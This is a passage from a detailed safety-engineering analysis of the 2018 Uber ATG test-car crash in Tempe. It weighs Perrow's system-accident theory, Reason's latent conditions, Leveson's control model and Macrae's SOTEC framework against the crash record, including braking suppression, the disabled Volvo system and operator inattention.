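The link between the software and the operator is even better evidence for Perrow's view, because improving one part could make the whole more dangerous. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the software misses one hazard in 1,000, and an operator who sees it make frequent mistakes looks away only 1 percent of the time. Both then fail together in one hazard out of 100,000. Now suppose the software improves until it misses only one hazard in 10,000, but the operator comes to trust it and looks away 34 percent of the time, as Rafaela Vasquez did on her last drive. Both now fail together in about one hazard out of 29,000,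 more than three times the earlier rate.

Only the 34 percent comes from the record, and one operator's behavior on one night may not be typical. The calculation also overstates the risk by treating every glance away as a missed hazard. But it shows the problem with judging a company's safeguards separately. According to Kroll and colleagues, organizations often estimate risk by multiplying the probabilities of component failures, then ignore the result because it is so small. Multiplying these probabilities underestimates the risk when one safeguard's failure makes another's more likely.

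Parts of the system were much less complex than this argument suggests. The software detected an object, classified it, assigned it a goal, predicted its path and planned the car's motion, in that order. A wrong label led to a wrong goal and a wrong prediction because the designers had connected those steps. This sequence resembles the assembly line Perrow used as an example of a linear system. The operator's attention is the better example of an interaction outside the normal sequence, because no step in the software was meant to affect how closely she watched the road.

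### Safety measures that contributed to the crash

Perrow held that safeguards can cause accidents. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. He also cited the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defense system and argued that backup systems may do more harm than good.

Action suppression fits this pattern well. Uber ATG added the one-second delay to protect people from violent braking for hazards that were not there. In Tempe the hazard was real. The delay worked as its designers intended, but it made the car more dangerous to the person in front of it by using up almost all the time left before impact.

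The decision about Volvo's system also fits Perrow's theory, though less well. His list of complex features includes interconnected subsystems and "multiple and interacting controls," and the conflicts between the two systems' radars and braking commands were examples of both. Adding one collision avoidance system to a car had made it hard to keep the other. But Uber ATG and Volvo had noticed the conflict, so this interaction was not unexpected. They dealt with it by removing a safeguard, whereas Perrow warns mainly about the trouble caused by adding safeguards.

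The human operator may have been the safeguard with the most far-reaching effect. Because she was there to take over, Uber ATG could regard restricted braking as acceptable. Each time the company weakened an automatic protection, it relied on her more, and that reliance may have made the weakening easier to justify. This last point is an inference, as the record gives no sign that anyone at Uber ATG argued in those terms. Without an operator in the car, the company might have written stricter braking rules, or it might just have tested fewer cars.

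The repairs after the crash could, in principle, create the same kind of problem. Letting both braking systems run together restored a layer of protection, but the rules for which had priority added interactions that engineers had to understand. There is no evidence that the arrangement caused trouble, and the NTSB judged that it reduced the risk.

### How tightly coupled the system was

At Three Mile Island, a newcomer's insight about two hours into the accident prevented a complete meltdown. The critical events in Tempe took less than six seconds. But coupling depends on how much time people need as well as how much they have, and the only action required in Tempe was pressing a brake pedal.

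The amount of slack depends on the moment from which it is measured. Full braking could have stopped the car until about 1.1 seconds before impact, which was 4.5 seconds after the first radar detection but only about a tenth of a second after the ADS recognized the emergency. An attentive operator would have had about 2.7 seconds.

The prediction rules, not the street, caused that timing by using up nearly all of the several seconds available. Perrow considered a system loosely coupled when people can delay a process or reach the same goal another way. The test car met that description for most of its approach to Herzberg because it could have slowed down.

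*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on automation and nuclear weapons, defines slack as time, visibility and the opportunity for a human to intervene, and warns that automation can reduce all three by speeding events up to machine pace. On North Mill Avenue, the operator could intervene at any moment by taking control. Time was short but probably sufficient. The operator had a good view through the windshield but a poor view of what the software was doing.

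Reducing speed was the easiest way to loosen the coupling. At 25 mph, the limit Uber ATG later set for its tests, a car covers 44 feet in 1.2 seconds. Under the revised braking limits, it would need about 36 feet to stop, assuming the brakes responded without delay. The car could therefore have stopped in time even if the software had recognized Herzberg just as late. In this case, the kind of redesign that Perrow recommended would have meant testing at a lower speed and on a different road.

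### What the operator could have understood

PSNet (2019), a US government website on patient safety, summarizes Perrow's idea of complexity as meaning that no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. By that standard, the ADS was hard to understand from the driver's seat. While the car was moving, the tablet displayed the route and the car's progress along it. Nothing in the NTSB's description suggests that the tablet showed how the software had labeled an object or what path it had predicted for the object.

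The car's alerts could have added to the confusion. The ADS warned the operator before it disengaged but not when it suppressed braking, so an operator could reasonably have taken silence to mean that the car was handling the situation.

Uber ATG also expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had made a mistake or misclassified something. This was difficult to judge. Suppose an operator saw Herzberg as soon as the car left the curve, 243 feet from her, and waited to see whether it would slow down. A car braking comfortably, at about 3 m/s², would begin to slow about 212 feet from her. By the time the operator noticed that the car had not slowed, the operator would have had about 2.2 seconds to apply the brakes fully, instead of 2.7. That is probably enough for someone already watching the pedestrian with a foot above the pedal, but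 it leaves little time to hesitate.

The car also gave a misleading signal of the kind Perrow described at Three Mile Island. An operator who was watching the road might have felt the car slow for its turn at Curry Road and assumed that it had detected Herzberg.

None of this is known to have affected Vasquez. Because she was looking down, no display or movement of the car could have misled her about the woman ahead. She also did not need to understand the software, since a driver who sees someone walking into the car's path can brake without knowing what the software is doing. Of Perrow's tests, the Tempe crash comes closest to failing the third outright.

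A defender could answer that the misunderstanding had developed over months. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the crash as an example in its discussion of mental models, the pictures people form of how a system behaves. Each of Vasquez's earlier laps showed her accurately how the car usually behaved, but together they may have led her to form a false belief about how it would behave when a person pushed a bicycle across the road.

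The reply is psychologically plausible, but it stretches the test considerably. Perrow was writing about people who try to make sense of an emergency and cannot. If months of misplaced trust count as a "critical period," nearly every accident involving an overconfident worker would pass the test. One could instead count the software as the operator, since it was driving and never identified what was in front of it, but then any serious perception error by a computer would also pass.

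Perrow's account of how organizations should handle systems that are both complex and tightly coupled is more useful here. He saw a dilemma in such systems, because managers need to fix responses in advance for events that move fast, but operators need discretion to handle surprises. Uber ATG tried to do both by fixing the software's emergency response in advance and leaving the rest to the operator's discretion, but it did not tell her when the software had withheld braking.

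### Objections to calling it a system accident

Uber ATG expected both jaywalkers and software mistakes. It had therefore planned for a sequence in which a pedestrian appears, the software misses her and the operator has to brake. The last step failed because the operator was not looking. On this description, the crash was a component failure accident.

Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, also described the crash in linear terms. As quoted in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), he called it "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that had not made safety its top priority. Perrow's theory distinguishes system accidents from such chains. Hindsight may partly explain Sumwalt's description, however, because an investigator who works backward from a death will usually find one event leading to the next.

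The company's decisions were also easy to reverse, which Perrow treated as a sign of loose coupling. Uber ATG could have put a second person back in each car on any day before the crash, and it stopped all testing the day after. Any tight coupling was limited to the seconds before impact.

The changes Uber ATG made after the crash also suggest that it was not a system accident. Perrow cited a study by Scott Snook of an incident in which US fighters shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials. Many small mistakes had combined on one flight out of more than a thousand, and the hundreds of corrective steps that followed were largely irrelevant to what had happened. Uber ATG's changes were directly relevant to the crash, and the NTSB thought some of them could have altered the outcome.

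Perrow's purest kind of system accident also involves no pressure to produce and no serious wrongdoing by anyone. Uber ATG was under pressure to show progress, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. The crash was therefore not a pure case, but it may still count as a system accident, since Perrow accepted that production pressure creates more of the small failures that can interact.

Kroll and colleagues object to this kind of explanation altogether. They call it a common misconception that disasters are freak accidents caused by "inherently unforeseeable interactions in complex systems." In their view, people usually knew about the hazards and failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. Their examples include Chernobyl, Bhopal and *Challenger*, none of which Perrow counted as a system accident either. They disagree with Perrow mainly about how many accidents people could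 not have prevented.

A more technical objection is that the classification depends partly on how an analyst divides the system into parts. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an article that applies the theory to aviation, points out that the interface between two parts can itself be considered a part. In Tempe, the most important interface was the handover of an emergency from the software to the operator. If that handover was a component, it was badly designed, and the crash looks more like a component failure. The objection does not rule out interaction between the parts.

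### Foreseeing the parts and foreseeing the combination

Defenders of this view mainly reply that people at Uber ATG could have known about each weakness without foreseeing how they would combine. They could have known that pedestrians jaywalk, that the software changes how it classifies objects, that it delays braking and that operators get bored, but not have pictured all four happening at once. The record supports this for some of these interactions but not for others.

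| Connection | What the record shows from before the crash |
|---|---|
| Uber's ADS and Volvo's braking | Both companies had identified the conflict and accepted the shutoff |
| Braking limits and the operator | Uber ATG had made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency |
| Reliable automation and inattention | Researchers had documented the effect by 1993; the NTSB found that Uber ATG did not adequately recognize it |
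| Late recognition and the one-second delay | An engineer could have deduced the result from the rules; there is no sign that anyone did |
| Changing labels and lost history | The rule was deliberate; there is no sign that anyone traced its effect on a person pushing a bicycle |
| All of these together | No sign that anyone had considered them |

The lack of evidence in the last three rows only weakly supports the defender. The NTSB was investigating the crash and did not set out to record everything Uber ATG's engineers had discussed, so someone may have raised the problem in a conversation or document that never became public.

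How much the table helps also depends on what "unanticipated" means. In his encyclopedia entry, Perrow wrote of failures interacting in ways that "could not be anticipated." The Psych Safety summary of his book uses an easier standard, that the designers did not anticipate the interaction. Kroll and colleagues come close to this standard when they cite Perrow for the idea that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system. The Tempe crash may well meet the easier standard, but it is much harder to show that the interaction could not have been anticipated.

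The software rules were few, and Uber ATG had written them itself. The company already had motorized dummies for training operators, so it could have run a test like Thatcham Research's before the crash, although it might not have thought to include a bicycle. But according to Macrae, Uber ATG could put new software on public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests or meeting formal safety requirements. He also noted reports that it had disbanded a team of specialist operators who tested the cars in difficult situations. If nobody was required to look for dangerous combinations, the failure to find this one is weak evidence that it could not have been found.

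Hindsight makes such tests look more obvious than they were. Perrow described a chemical plant in West Virginia that federal workplace inspectors declared very safe shortly before an accident. Afterward, they returned and called the plant an accident waiting to happen. An engineer planning track tests in early 2018 would have had a long list of possible scenarios, and a person pushing a bicycle outside a crosswalk might not have been near the top.

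Perrow also complained that investigators rarely study the places where the same conditions existed and nothing happened. The rest of Uber ATG's Volvo test fleet ran the same software at the time of the crash, and operators had been working alone for about five months, yet no other car had hit a pedestrian. The crash must have had further causes, most likely a pedestrian whom the software kept relabeling and an operator who looked down for several seconds at that moment.

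Macrae cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only 2.1 more feet, or about a third of a second, to get clear of the car. This close timing fits Perrow's view that everything had to come together in just the right way for a system accident to cause serious harm. But every collision between a moving car and a pedestrian depends on such timing, including those in which the driver is looking at a phone.

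## Analyses of the crash as a failure of control across people, companies and software

Uber ATG knew that its software made mistakes and that some of its operators used their phones, and it had arrangements for dealing with both. Some researchers have studied why those arrangements failed, mainly by examining who was supposed to control each hazard, what information reached them, and what they could do about it.

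In 2004, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson built a model that treats accidents as failures of control. In her model, each level of a system, from legislators down to operators, sets limits on the level below and needs feedback on whether those limits hold. Accidents happen when a limit is missing or nobody enforces it, often because the feedback is late, wrong or absent. Similarly, if a thermostat's sensor stops working, the room can get cold even though the heater is fine.

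### Eight methods applied to the same crash

*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, a 2019 study by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, applied eight methods of accident analysis to the Tempe crash. Britain had national bodies to investigate aviation, shipping and rail accidents, but none for its roughly 1,700 road deaths a year. The study was part of a project to develop one, and the crash was a test case for choosing the new body's method.

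| Method | How it works | Result for Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Places decisions and events on levels, from government down to equipment, and links those that influenced one another | 39 decisions, actions and events on eight levels, involving 19 actors |
| Bow-Tie | Puts a dangerous event in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other | Six threats leading to a failure to detect the pedestrian |
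| Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) | Draws networks of tasks, information and people, and marks the points that worked badly | Faults at 9 of 16 points in the task network, 8 of 26 in the information network and 5 of 19 in the social network |
| Fault tree | Works backward from the accident through the causes that produced it | Three immediate causes: the pedestrian's choice of crossing point, the lack of emergency braking and the operator's late reaction |
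| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Maps a system's normal functions and looks for variations that combine badly | 7 of 13 functions did not work as safe operation required |
| Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme (HFACS) | Sorts failures into fixed categories derived from Reason's model | 12 failures: 3 unsafe acts, 6 preconditions, 2 in supervision and 1 in the organization |
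| STAMP-CAST | Uses Leveson's model to map who controls whom and find flaws in control and feedback | Failures at every level, mostly of control rather than feedback |
| Sequential Timed Event Plotting (STEP) | Sets out each actor's actions side by side on a timeline | A sequence from the car leaving the garage to the operator's emergency call |

The number of causes an analysis finds depends heavily on the method. Using the same evidence, the same researchers found anything from three immediate causes to 39 contributing events. The fault tree also had lower branches, such as working alone on eight-hour shifts, but it did not extend to regulators or standards bodies.

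Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap, along with the Actor Map, which lists who shared responsibility for safety. Only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST covered every level of the system, and AcciMap also satisfied six of seven principles of accident causation drawn from Jens Rasmussen's work. But AcciMap also comes from Rasmussen's work, which gave it an advantage on that test, as the researchers partly acknowledged. They also rated the methods' practicality themselves. On the other hand, Stanton had helped create the version of EAST in the comparison, and he did not choose it.

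The AcciMap led to 21 recommendations. Ten were for new standards, laws or permits, or for their enforcement. Several others were that Uber should analyze operators' workload, leave the car's own safety systems on, and put two drivers with dual controls in each car so that one always watched the road. There were also recommendations that city planners fence off medians that look like crossings and improve the lighting, and that drivers put their phones in the glovebox before setting off.

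Some of this analysis rested on claims that later proved wrong. The researchers used news reports and the investigators' preliminary report, because the NTSB did not adopt its final report until November 2019. They wrote that Uber's software had called for emergency braking that Uber's engineers had disabled, which merges Uber's braking rules with the shutdown of Volvo's system. They also described the road as unlit, but it was lit, so this crash gives little support to the recommendation about lighting. They found no standard from SAE International for testing automated vehicles on the road, but SAE had published guidelines in 2015. These errors came from the early evidence rather than from AcciMap, and applying eight methods did not reveal them.

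### The loop that was supposed to keep the operator watching

Using STAMP-CAST, Stanton et al. found that the failures were mainly of control rather than feedback. That result also needs revising, because they did not have the NTSB's later findings about how Uber ATG supervised its operators, which make feedback look much more important. The table applies Leveson's approach to the operator's attention.

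| Part of the loop | At Uber ATG | In Vasquez's case |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Watch the road and do not use a phone | She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving |
| People in control | 16 supervisors for 254 operators in Tempe | Nobody appears to have watched her videos before the crash |
| Means of control | Training, a phone ban, retraining and dismissal | She had the training and knew about the ban, but had never received a reprimand |
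| Sensor | A camera facing the driver's seat | It recorded her glances |
| Feedback | Occasional video checks and reports from other employees | No one reported her, and the company rewarded her performance in late 2017 |

The sensor worked, but its information did not reach anyone who could act on it. Supervisors usually waited for a report before they looked at a recording, so removing the second operator cut off a source of those reports. It also removed the one person who could have told the remaining operator at once to look up. The feedback supervisors did have was misleading, because Vasquez's clean record and her reward gave them no reason to check on her.

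The loop was also too slow to correct Vasquez's last glance down, which lasted 5 seconds. A colleague beside her could have spoken within a second or two. Reviewing the video the next morning could not have prevented that night's crash, although regular reviews might have ended her phone use earlier if it was a habit. Only a person or an alarm inside the car could have brought her attention back to the road in the final seconds, and Uber ATG added both after the crash.

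Managers above the supervisors had to judge whether the phone ban was working. They knew of 18 violations but, without a record of the checks that had found nothing, they could not tell how common phone use was. Finding 18 violations in 100 checks would have been a reason to stop testing, while finding 18 in 5,000, or about one in 280, might have been reassuring. Even a full count would have been hard to interpret, because checks that follow a complaint find more violations than random checks do.

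Uber ATG treated each violation as one operator's misconduct and retrained or fired that operator. This might correct the individual, but it did not show how many other operators were doing the same.

### Macrae's five sources of risk

One of the main themes of Carl Macrae's 2022 reanalysis is that Uber ATG had more information from its test cars than it could learn from. Macrae, a researcher at Nottingham University Business School, used 48 public documents: 18 from the NTSB's investigation, including statements from Uber ATG, Volvo and Thatcham; 7 from Uber, including its internal and external safety reviews; and 23 press reports.

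He coded the documents using constant comparative analysis. He labeled every relevant fact or process in each document, then compared the labels and combined them into broader concepts, going back and forth until the concepts accounted for the main patterns of failure. He then compared the results with existing theories and arranged them under five headings: structural, organizational, technological, epistemic (concerning knowledge) and cultural. Their initials form the name of his framework, SOTEC. The headings contain 24 patterns, and ideas from Perrow and Reason appear under the first two.

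| Source of risk | Where it arises | A finding from the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | In how parts of the system depend on one another | The cars depended on constant human vigilance; in 2016 Uber had used the need for a person at the controls to argue that California's rules should not apply to them |
| Organizational | In supervision, staffing and management | Uber ATG had not defined the safety skills that key jobs required |
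| Technological | In what the machine can and cannot do | In the three weeks before the crash, a human reportedly had to take over every 1 to 3 miles |
| Epistemic | In gaps in what people know about the system | Simulation was reportedly a low priority, and its engineers earned less than colleagues in other areas |
| Cultural | In shared values and assumptions | In 2016 Uber's chief executive at the time had called automated vehicles a threat to the company's existence if it was not among the first to offer them |

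The rate of human takeovers is hard to apply directly to Vasquez. At one takeover every 1 to 3 miles, an operator would have taken over about 4 to 11 times on each lap of the Tempe loop, but her car had driven itself for 19 minutes without a takeover. The loop was probably much easier than the fleet's usual routes, or the rate included many routine handovers. Either explanation would fit an operator who seldom needed to act and a company whose software was still far from ready.

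Macrae also cited a report that a test car's frequent braking and swerving had given an operator a mild concussion in late 2017. If the report is accurate, the engineers who restricted emergency maneuvers had evidence that false alarms could hurt someone inside the car, which makes their caution easier to understand.

The framework is most useful where it connects one source of risk to another. Macrae argued that Uber ATG's belief in human vigilance and its technical dependence on it reinforced each other, and that the company lacked the safety expertise to question either. This helps explain the weak feedback about operators, since managers who assumed that people could watch the road reliably for hours would have had little reason to measure whether they did.

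His main practical conclusion is that a company should limit its testing to what it can learn from. Robbie Miller, the manager who had warned executives by email, thought Uber ATG's fleet was too large for the staff who reviewed incidents. He told the company, "do not drive the cars more than is necessary." On this principle, a growing backlog of unreviewed incidents is itself a reason to take cars off the road.

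A backlog of incident reviews can also keep problems from reaching managers, who may then see no reason not to add cars. More cars produce more incidents, and reviews fall further behind. Stanton and colleagues noted that an AcciMap cannot show a system drifting from safe to unsafe in this way, and suggested adding diagrams of such reinforcing loops. There is evidence that Uber ATG reviewed incidents slowly and wanted to run more cars, but not that the slow reviews encouraged it to want more cars.

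Macrae called his framework provisional because it rests on one crash and on partly disputed press reports. The dispute matters most for the cultural findings, which depend heavily on journalists' accounts of what employees said. He also went further than the NTSB by writing that Volvo's emergency braking would likely have prevented a fatal collision.

The 24 patterns also overlap. The one-second delay in emergency braking appears under the structural and technological headings, and the lack of any alert about it appears under the organizational one. The move to a single operator appears under the organizational, epistemic and cultural headings. The overlap shows how many effects one decision can have, but the patterns are therefore not 24 separate causes.

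### Whose job it was to act

Those who could have acted did not necessarily have a duty to do so. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) developed a way to diagram such duties and used the Tempe crash as an example. Each link in the diagram takes the form "Actor A is responsible for occurrence O." An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI-based system, and an occurrence can be a decision, an action or an omission.

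The diagram distinguishes four kinds of responsibility. Role responsibility is a task or duty that comes with a job. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, and legal responsibility includes liability to pay compensation or face punishment. Moral responsibility concerns praise and blame, and the researchers divided it further because a person may have to answer to others for an outcome they didn't voluntarily cause.

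They drew two diagrams of the situation. The first shows who had which task before the crash. The ADS had to warn of a collision, the operator had to watch for one and intervene, and Uber ATG had to monitor the operator's attention and assess the risks of testing. The second marks each task that went wrong with a word such as "late" or "insufficient", a technique adapted from safety reviews of industrial processes. They also changed the links to show what kind of responsibility followed.

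In the second diagram, the ADS is causally responsible for a late warning, but it cannot be morally or legally responsible because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. The operator is morally accountable for poor monitoring and a late intervention, and criminally liable for endangerment. Uber ATG is morally responsible for an insufficient safety culture. An accompanying table lists four failings by the company: poor monitoring of operators, poor risk assessment, turning off the Volvo's automatic braking, and an insufficient safety culture. Liability for each is listed as "not tested." The researchers regretted that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, because a trial might have clarified who is liable when an AI-based system contributes to a death.

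The diagram shows how the operator came to carry risks that began elsewhere. Poor risk assessment allowed weaknesses in the software, which delayed the warning, and the operator had to make up for the delay. The researchers call a person in this position a "liability sink," an idea close to Elish's moral crumple zone. Ryan and colleagues added that a more prompt warning would have given the operator more time, but that is true only if the software had also recognized Herzberg sooner.

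Their treatment of the company's risk assessment is less convincing. They held Uber ATG causally but not morally responsible for the failure, on the grounds that pressure to deliver may have made it less than voluntary. Pressure might excuse an engineer who was afraid to speak up, but it is a weaker excuse for the company as a whole, because its own leaders set many of the targets. Public documents did not name the people who made most of the decisions, so the researchers had to show Uber ATG as a single actor, and their diagram cannot distinguish individual engineers from the company.

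McDermid and Porter, two members of the York group, had earlier raised the possibility that nobody would be liable. In *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, they described a "responsibility gap" in which nobody has enough control over a system to assume responsibility for what it does. In the criminal case, somebody was held liable, because Vasquez pleaded guilty. The description does not fit Uber ATG well either, because the company controlled the software, the staffing and the supervision. That control was divided among many people, which made it hard to hold any one of them responsible.

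### Objections to these methods

All of these methods depend on the analyst's judgment. Stanton and colleagues acknowledged that there is little evidence on whether most of the eight methods give consistent or accurate results. AcciMap has no built-in list of categories, so two analysts could draw quite different maps of the same crash. Ryan and colleagues warned that judgments about accountability may be highly subjective.

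Long lists of causes also give little help to someone deciding what to fix first. The AcciMap puts the lack of international standards on the same diagram as the driver's phone without indicating which mattered more. One way to rank the causes is to ask whether changing each one alone would probably have saved Herzberg. There is a strong case that either working emergency braking or shutting the phone in the glovebox would have done so. An international standard would have helped only if it had covered the right problem and Uber ATG had followed it.

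Stanton and his colleagues instead proposed setting priorities by combining the maps from many crashes and counting how often each factor appears. This could work for common types of collision, but fatal crashes of test cars are too rare for a useful count. A frequent factor is also not necessarily important, because it may be just as frequent on trips that end safely.

The studies share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Macrae and Appicharla both relied heavily on the NTSB's documents. Ryan and colleagues relied mainly on the NTSB's final report, Uber ATG's own safety review and Macrae's article.

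The NTSB's record in turn depended partly on Uber ATG. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists two members of the group that gathered facts about Uber ATG's operations: an NTSB investigator and Uber ATG's head of system safety. The company's help was valuable because it had most of the relevant information. The NTSB still criticized the company severely, but later analyses cannot recover information that Uber ATG never wrote down.

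## Where the explanations disagree and how the evidence bears on them

The four explanations of the Tempe crash rely on almost the same facts. Someone can blame either Rafaela Vasquez or Uber ATG while accepting that she was looking down and that the company rarely checked its operators. The explanations differ on whether anyone could have foreseen the crash, whether the car's safeguards failed independently, what to conclude if any one of several changes would have saved Elaine Herzberg, and how a company should prevent another death.

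| Disagreement | Operator failure | Latent conditions (Reason) | System accident (Perrow) | Failure of control (Leveson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could people have foreseen it? | Yes; a person in the road is an ordinary hazard | Each weakness, yes; nobody had to foresee the combination | Perhaps each weakness, but not how they would interact | Yes, if the information had reached someone able to act |
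| Did the safeguards fail independently? | The operator was an adequate safeguard who neglected her job | Often, though one decision can weaken several | No; one failure made another more likely or more harmful | No; the same missing checks affected several |
| Would one change have been enough? | Yes, an operator watching the road | Yes, closing any one hole | Yes for that night, but other combinations would remain | Yes, if someone kept enforcing it |
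| What prevents the next crash? | Better selection and discipline | Finding and correcting weaknesses | Simpler, slower or less testing | Firmer limits and faster feedback |

Several of these predictions overlap, and evidence that fits two explanations equally well cannot decide between them.

### How much anyone had to foresee

Uber ATG had good reason to expect people to cross the road at night. In his statement accompanying the NTSB report, Bruce Landsberg wrote that nearly 75 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and more than 70 percent happen between intersections. The company had considered which conditions to exclude, since it kept its Tempe tests off highways and stopped them in heavy rain and snow, but it set no limits on testing at night.

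Uber ATG also had warning that people stop watching when a car drives itself. In 2017 the NTSB reported on a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla using its driver assistance system went under the side of a truck. The agency found that the probable cause included the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation, and it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect and alert inattentive drivers. The request covered cars sold to the public, not test vehicles, but the person in the driver's seat had much the same job in both. Uber ATG installed an alert of this kind only after Herzberg's death.

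This evidence supports Reason's claim that people could have noticed the weaknesses beforehand. It does not refute Perrow, who could reply that people may know about each weakness and still not know how the weaknesses will combine. Ten known weaknesses form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and no safety department can study every group closely.

Uber ATG needed to ask what would happen if the software missed a pedestrian while the operator was looking away, which did not require working out exactly how the software would fail. This was only one combination of failures, and the company knew that both occurred, since it expected software errors and had caught 18 operators using their phones. Its own design decisions meant that nothing else in the car would brake hard in that situation.

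Whether the crash was foreseeable therefore depends partly on how specific the prediction has to be. There is no sign that anyone predicted the full sequence of changing labels, lost history and delayed braking. But the company could have foreseen that the software might make a mistake while the operator was distracted, and that was enough for prevention. An alarm for a distracted operator, or a second braking system, can work whatever the reason for the software's mistake. On this point the evidence favors Reason's explanation over Perrow's.

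Uber ATG's takeover records could help test that judgment. When an operator took control from the ADS, the tablet displayed two icons for ten seconds. The operator was supposed to press "Critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous, or "Autonomy" if the software had only behaved oddly. A count of critical takeovers involving pedestrians away from crosswalks would show how often attentive operators had already corrected similar mistakes by the software. The NTSB did not publish such a count. A high count would mean that the company had been warned of the problem repeatedly, which would greatly weaken the case for a system accident. A count near zero would strengthen that case, although operators may not have pressed an icon every time.

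### Whether the safeguards were independent

The car had three possible protections against hitting a pedestrian: Uber's software, Volvo's emergency braking and the operator. Independent protections are valuable because they rarely fail together. If two independent protections each miss one hazard in 100, both miss only one in 10,000.

Uber ATG's protections were not independent in this way. The software withheld hard braking partly because an operator was there to take over. Uber ATG had turned off Volvo's system because it could conflict with the ADS, so in an emergency the car depended on the software and the operator. The operator had sat through 73 laps of the route and, according to Macrae, 152 hours of automated driving, which was likely to make her trust the software. The software also gave her no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

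Macrae named several patterns in this arrangement. "Vigilance dependencies" are functions that rely on a person's constant attention. In a "failure cascade," an error in one function deprives the next of what it needs, as when the changing labels prevented a correct path prediction and so delayed any response. A "disruption amplifier" turns a manageable problem into a critical one, as the one-second braking delay did. All three describe failures that spread from one part to another, which supports Perrow's view of how the system was built but does not show that nobody could have foreseen those connections.

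The operator may have added little protection. Suppose the software misses ten hazards that require a response. Suppose also that the operator misses 34 percent of hazards, the share of moving time that Vasquez spent looking down, and that her lapses are independent of the software's. She would then miss 3.4 of those ten hazards, so her presence would cut the risk only about threefold.

Her lapses may instead be more common where the software is weak. Suppose 900 of the hazards arise at junctions and crosswalks, where the software misses one and she misses 30 percent. The other 100 arise on quiet stretches, where the software misses nine and she misses 70 percent. She still misses 34 percent of all hazards, but she and the software both miss 6.6 of them (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 9).

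| When the operator's lapses happen | Missed by the software | Missed by both | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the software's mistakes | 10 | 3.4 | About threefold |
| More often where the software is weak | 10 | 6.6 | About 1.5-fold |
| During every one of the software's mistakes | 10 | 10 | None |

In the last row, the operator still misses only 34 percent of hazards overall, yet she provides no protection. So knowing how often she looks away is not enough to work out how much safer she makes the car.

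There is a little evidence that the lapses coincided in this way in Tempe. The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and Vasquez had taken her longest glance down on the same section of North Mill Avenue one lap earlier. She may also have expected nothing to happen there. But one glance by one operator is weak evidence, and the NTSB did not publish a map of where she looked away.

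A car's errors can also draw a distracted operator's attention back to the road. If the car brakes sharply or swerves when its software can't interpret the scene, the operator will look up, and so may catch those mistakes more often than others. Uber ATG's rules made this less likely by suppressing abrupt maneuvers. In the last six seconds the car slowed only gently, for its turn, which gave the operator in Tempe little reason to look up.

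The share of time spent looking down only roughly indicates the share of hazards missed, because a glance matters only if it leaves too little time to respond. If an operator has 2.7 seconds to apply the brakes fully, as Vasquez did after the curve, and needs 1.5 seconds once she looks up, she can safely be looking away for the first 1.2 seconds. If every glance lasted 2.56 seconds, the average that Wired reported for Vasquez, she would respond too late to about 18 percent of hazards, and her presence would cut the risk between five- and sixfold. Glances of uneven length would raise the 18 percent, because most of the late responses would come from the long ones. An operator can also face the road while thinking about a television show, and she would look attentive on camera.

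The same arithmetic gives some support to people who blame Vasquez. An operator who independently missed 5 percent of hazards would cut the risk twentyfold, so it matters a great deal whether her behavior was typical. To find out, investigators would have needed to measure where many operators looked on ordinary nights. Uber ATG had the recordings, but the NTSB's published analysis covers only Vasquez's last trip.

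### Changes that would have been enough on their own

The evidence that a single change would have saved Herzberg is much stronger for some changes than for others. The table is based only on that night's conditions, with everything except the one change held constant.

| Change | Probable result | Strength of evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator watching the road | Crash avoided or less severe | Strong: braking tests and sight lines at the site | How quickly a person supervising automation would have braked |
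| Volvo's emergency braking left on | Crash avoided or a much slower impact | Fairly strong: Volvo's simulation and Thatcham's track test | Ideal sensors in the simulation; no published number of track runs |
| A second operator in the car | Possibly a warning in time, or less phone use throughout the trip | Limited: the NTSB's reasoning and operators' accounts | No test; the second person might also have been looking at a screen |
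| Full braking as soon as the ADS recognized an emergency | A stop just short of her or a slow impact | Limited: calculation only | Any delay in the brakes would have used up the 5-foot margin |
| Tracking history kept when the label changed | Uncertain | Weak: Uber's simulation used a new version of the whole software | No run in which this was the only change |

The first two changes would probably have saved her life. Full braking might also have saved her, but only if Uber ATG had changed several braking rules at once.

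The second operator is the hardest case to judge, because a colleague could have helped in two ways. A colleague who was looking up at the right time could have shouted a warning in the last few seconds. A colleague could also have discouraged the phone use, by objecting or just by being there, at any time during the 39 minutes on public roads. Discouraging the phone use seems more likely to have changed the outcome, but no experiment measures this effect.

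A list of several changes that would each have prevented the crash is consistent with both Reason's theory and Perrow's. In Reason's theory, an accident requires holes in every slice of cheese to line up, so closing any one hole prevents it. In Perrow's account, removing any one of the four failures at Three Mile Island might also have prevented that accident. Whenever several safeguards fail together and any one of them could have stopped the harm, several of the repairs made afterward would have prevented it. The length of the list mainly shows that the system lacked one more working safeguard.

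The history of the repairs is more informative than their number. Volvo had fitted the emergency braking at the factory. Uber ATG had put a second operator in each car until the autumn before the crash, and it also wrote the braking and tracking rules. Four of the five repairs would therefore have reversed or revised a company decision, and the fifth was the safeguard those decisions relied on. This supports the latent-condition explanation, because Reason expected to find such decisions behind the last person's mistake.

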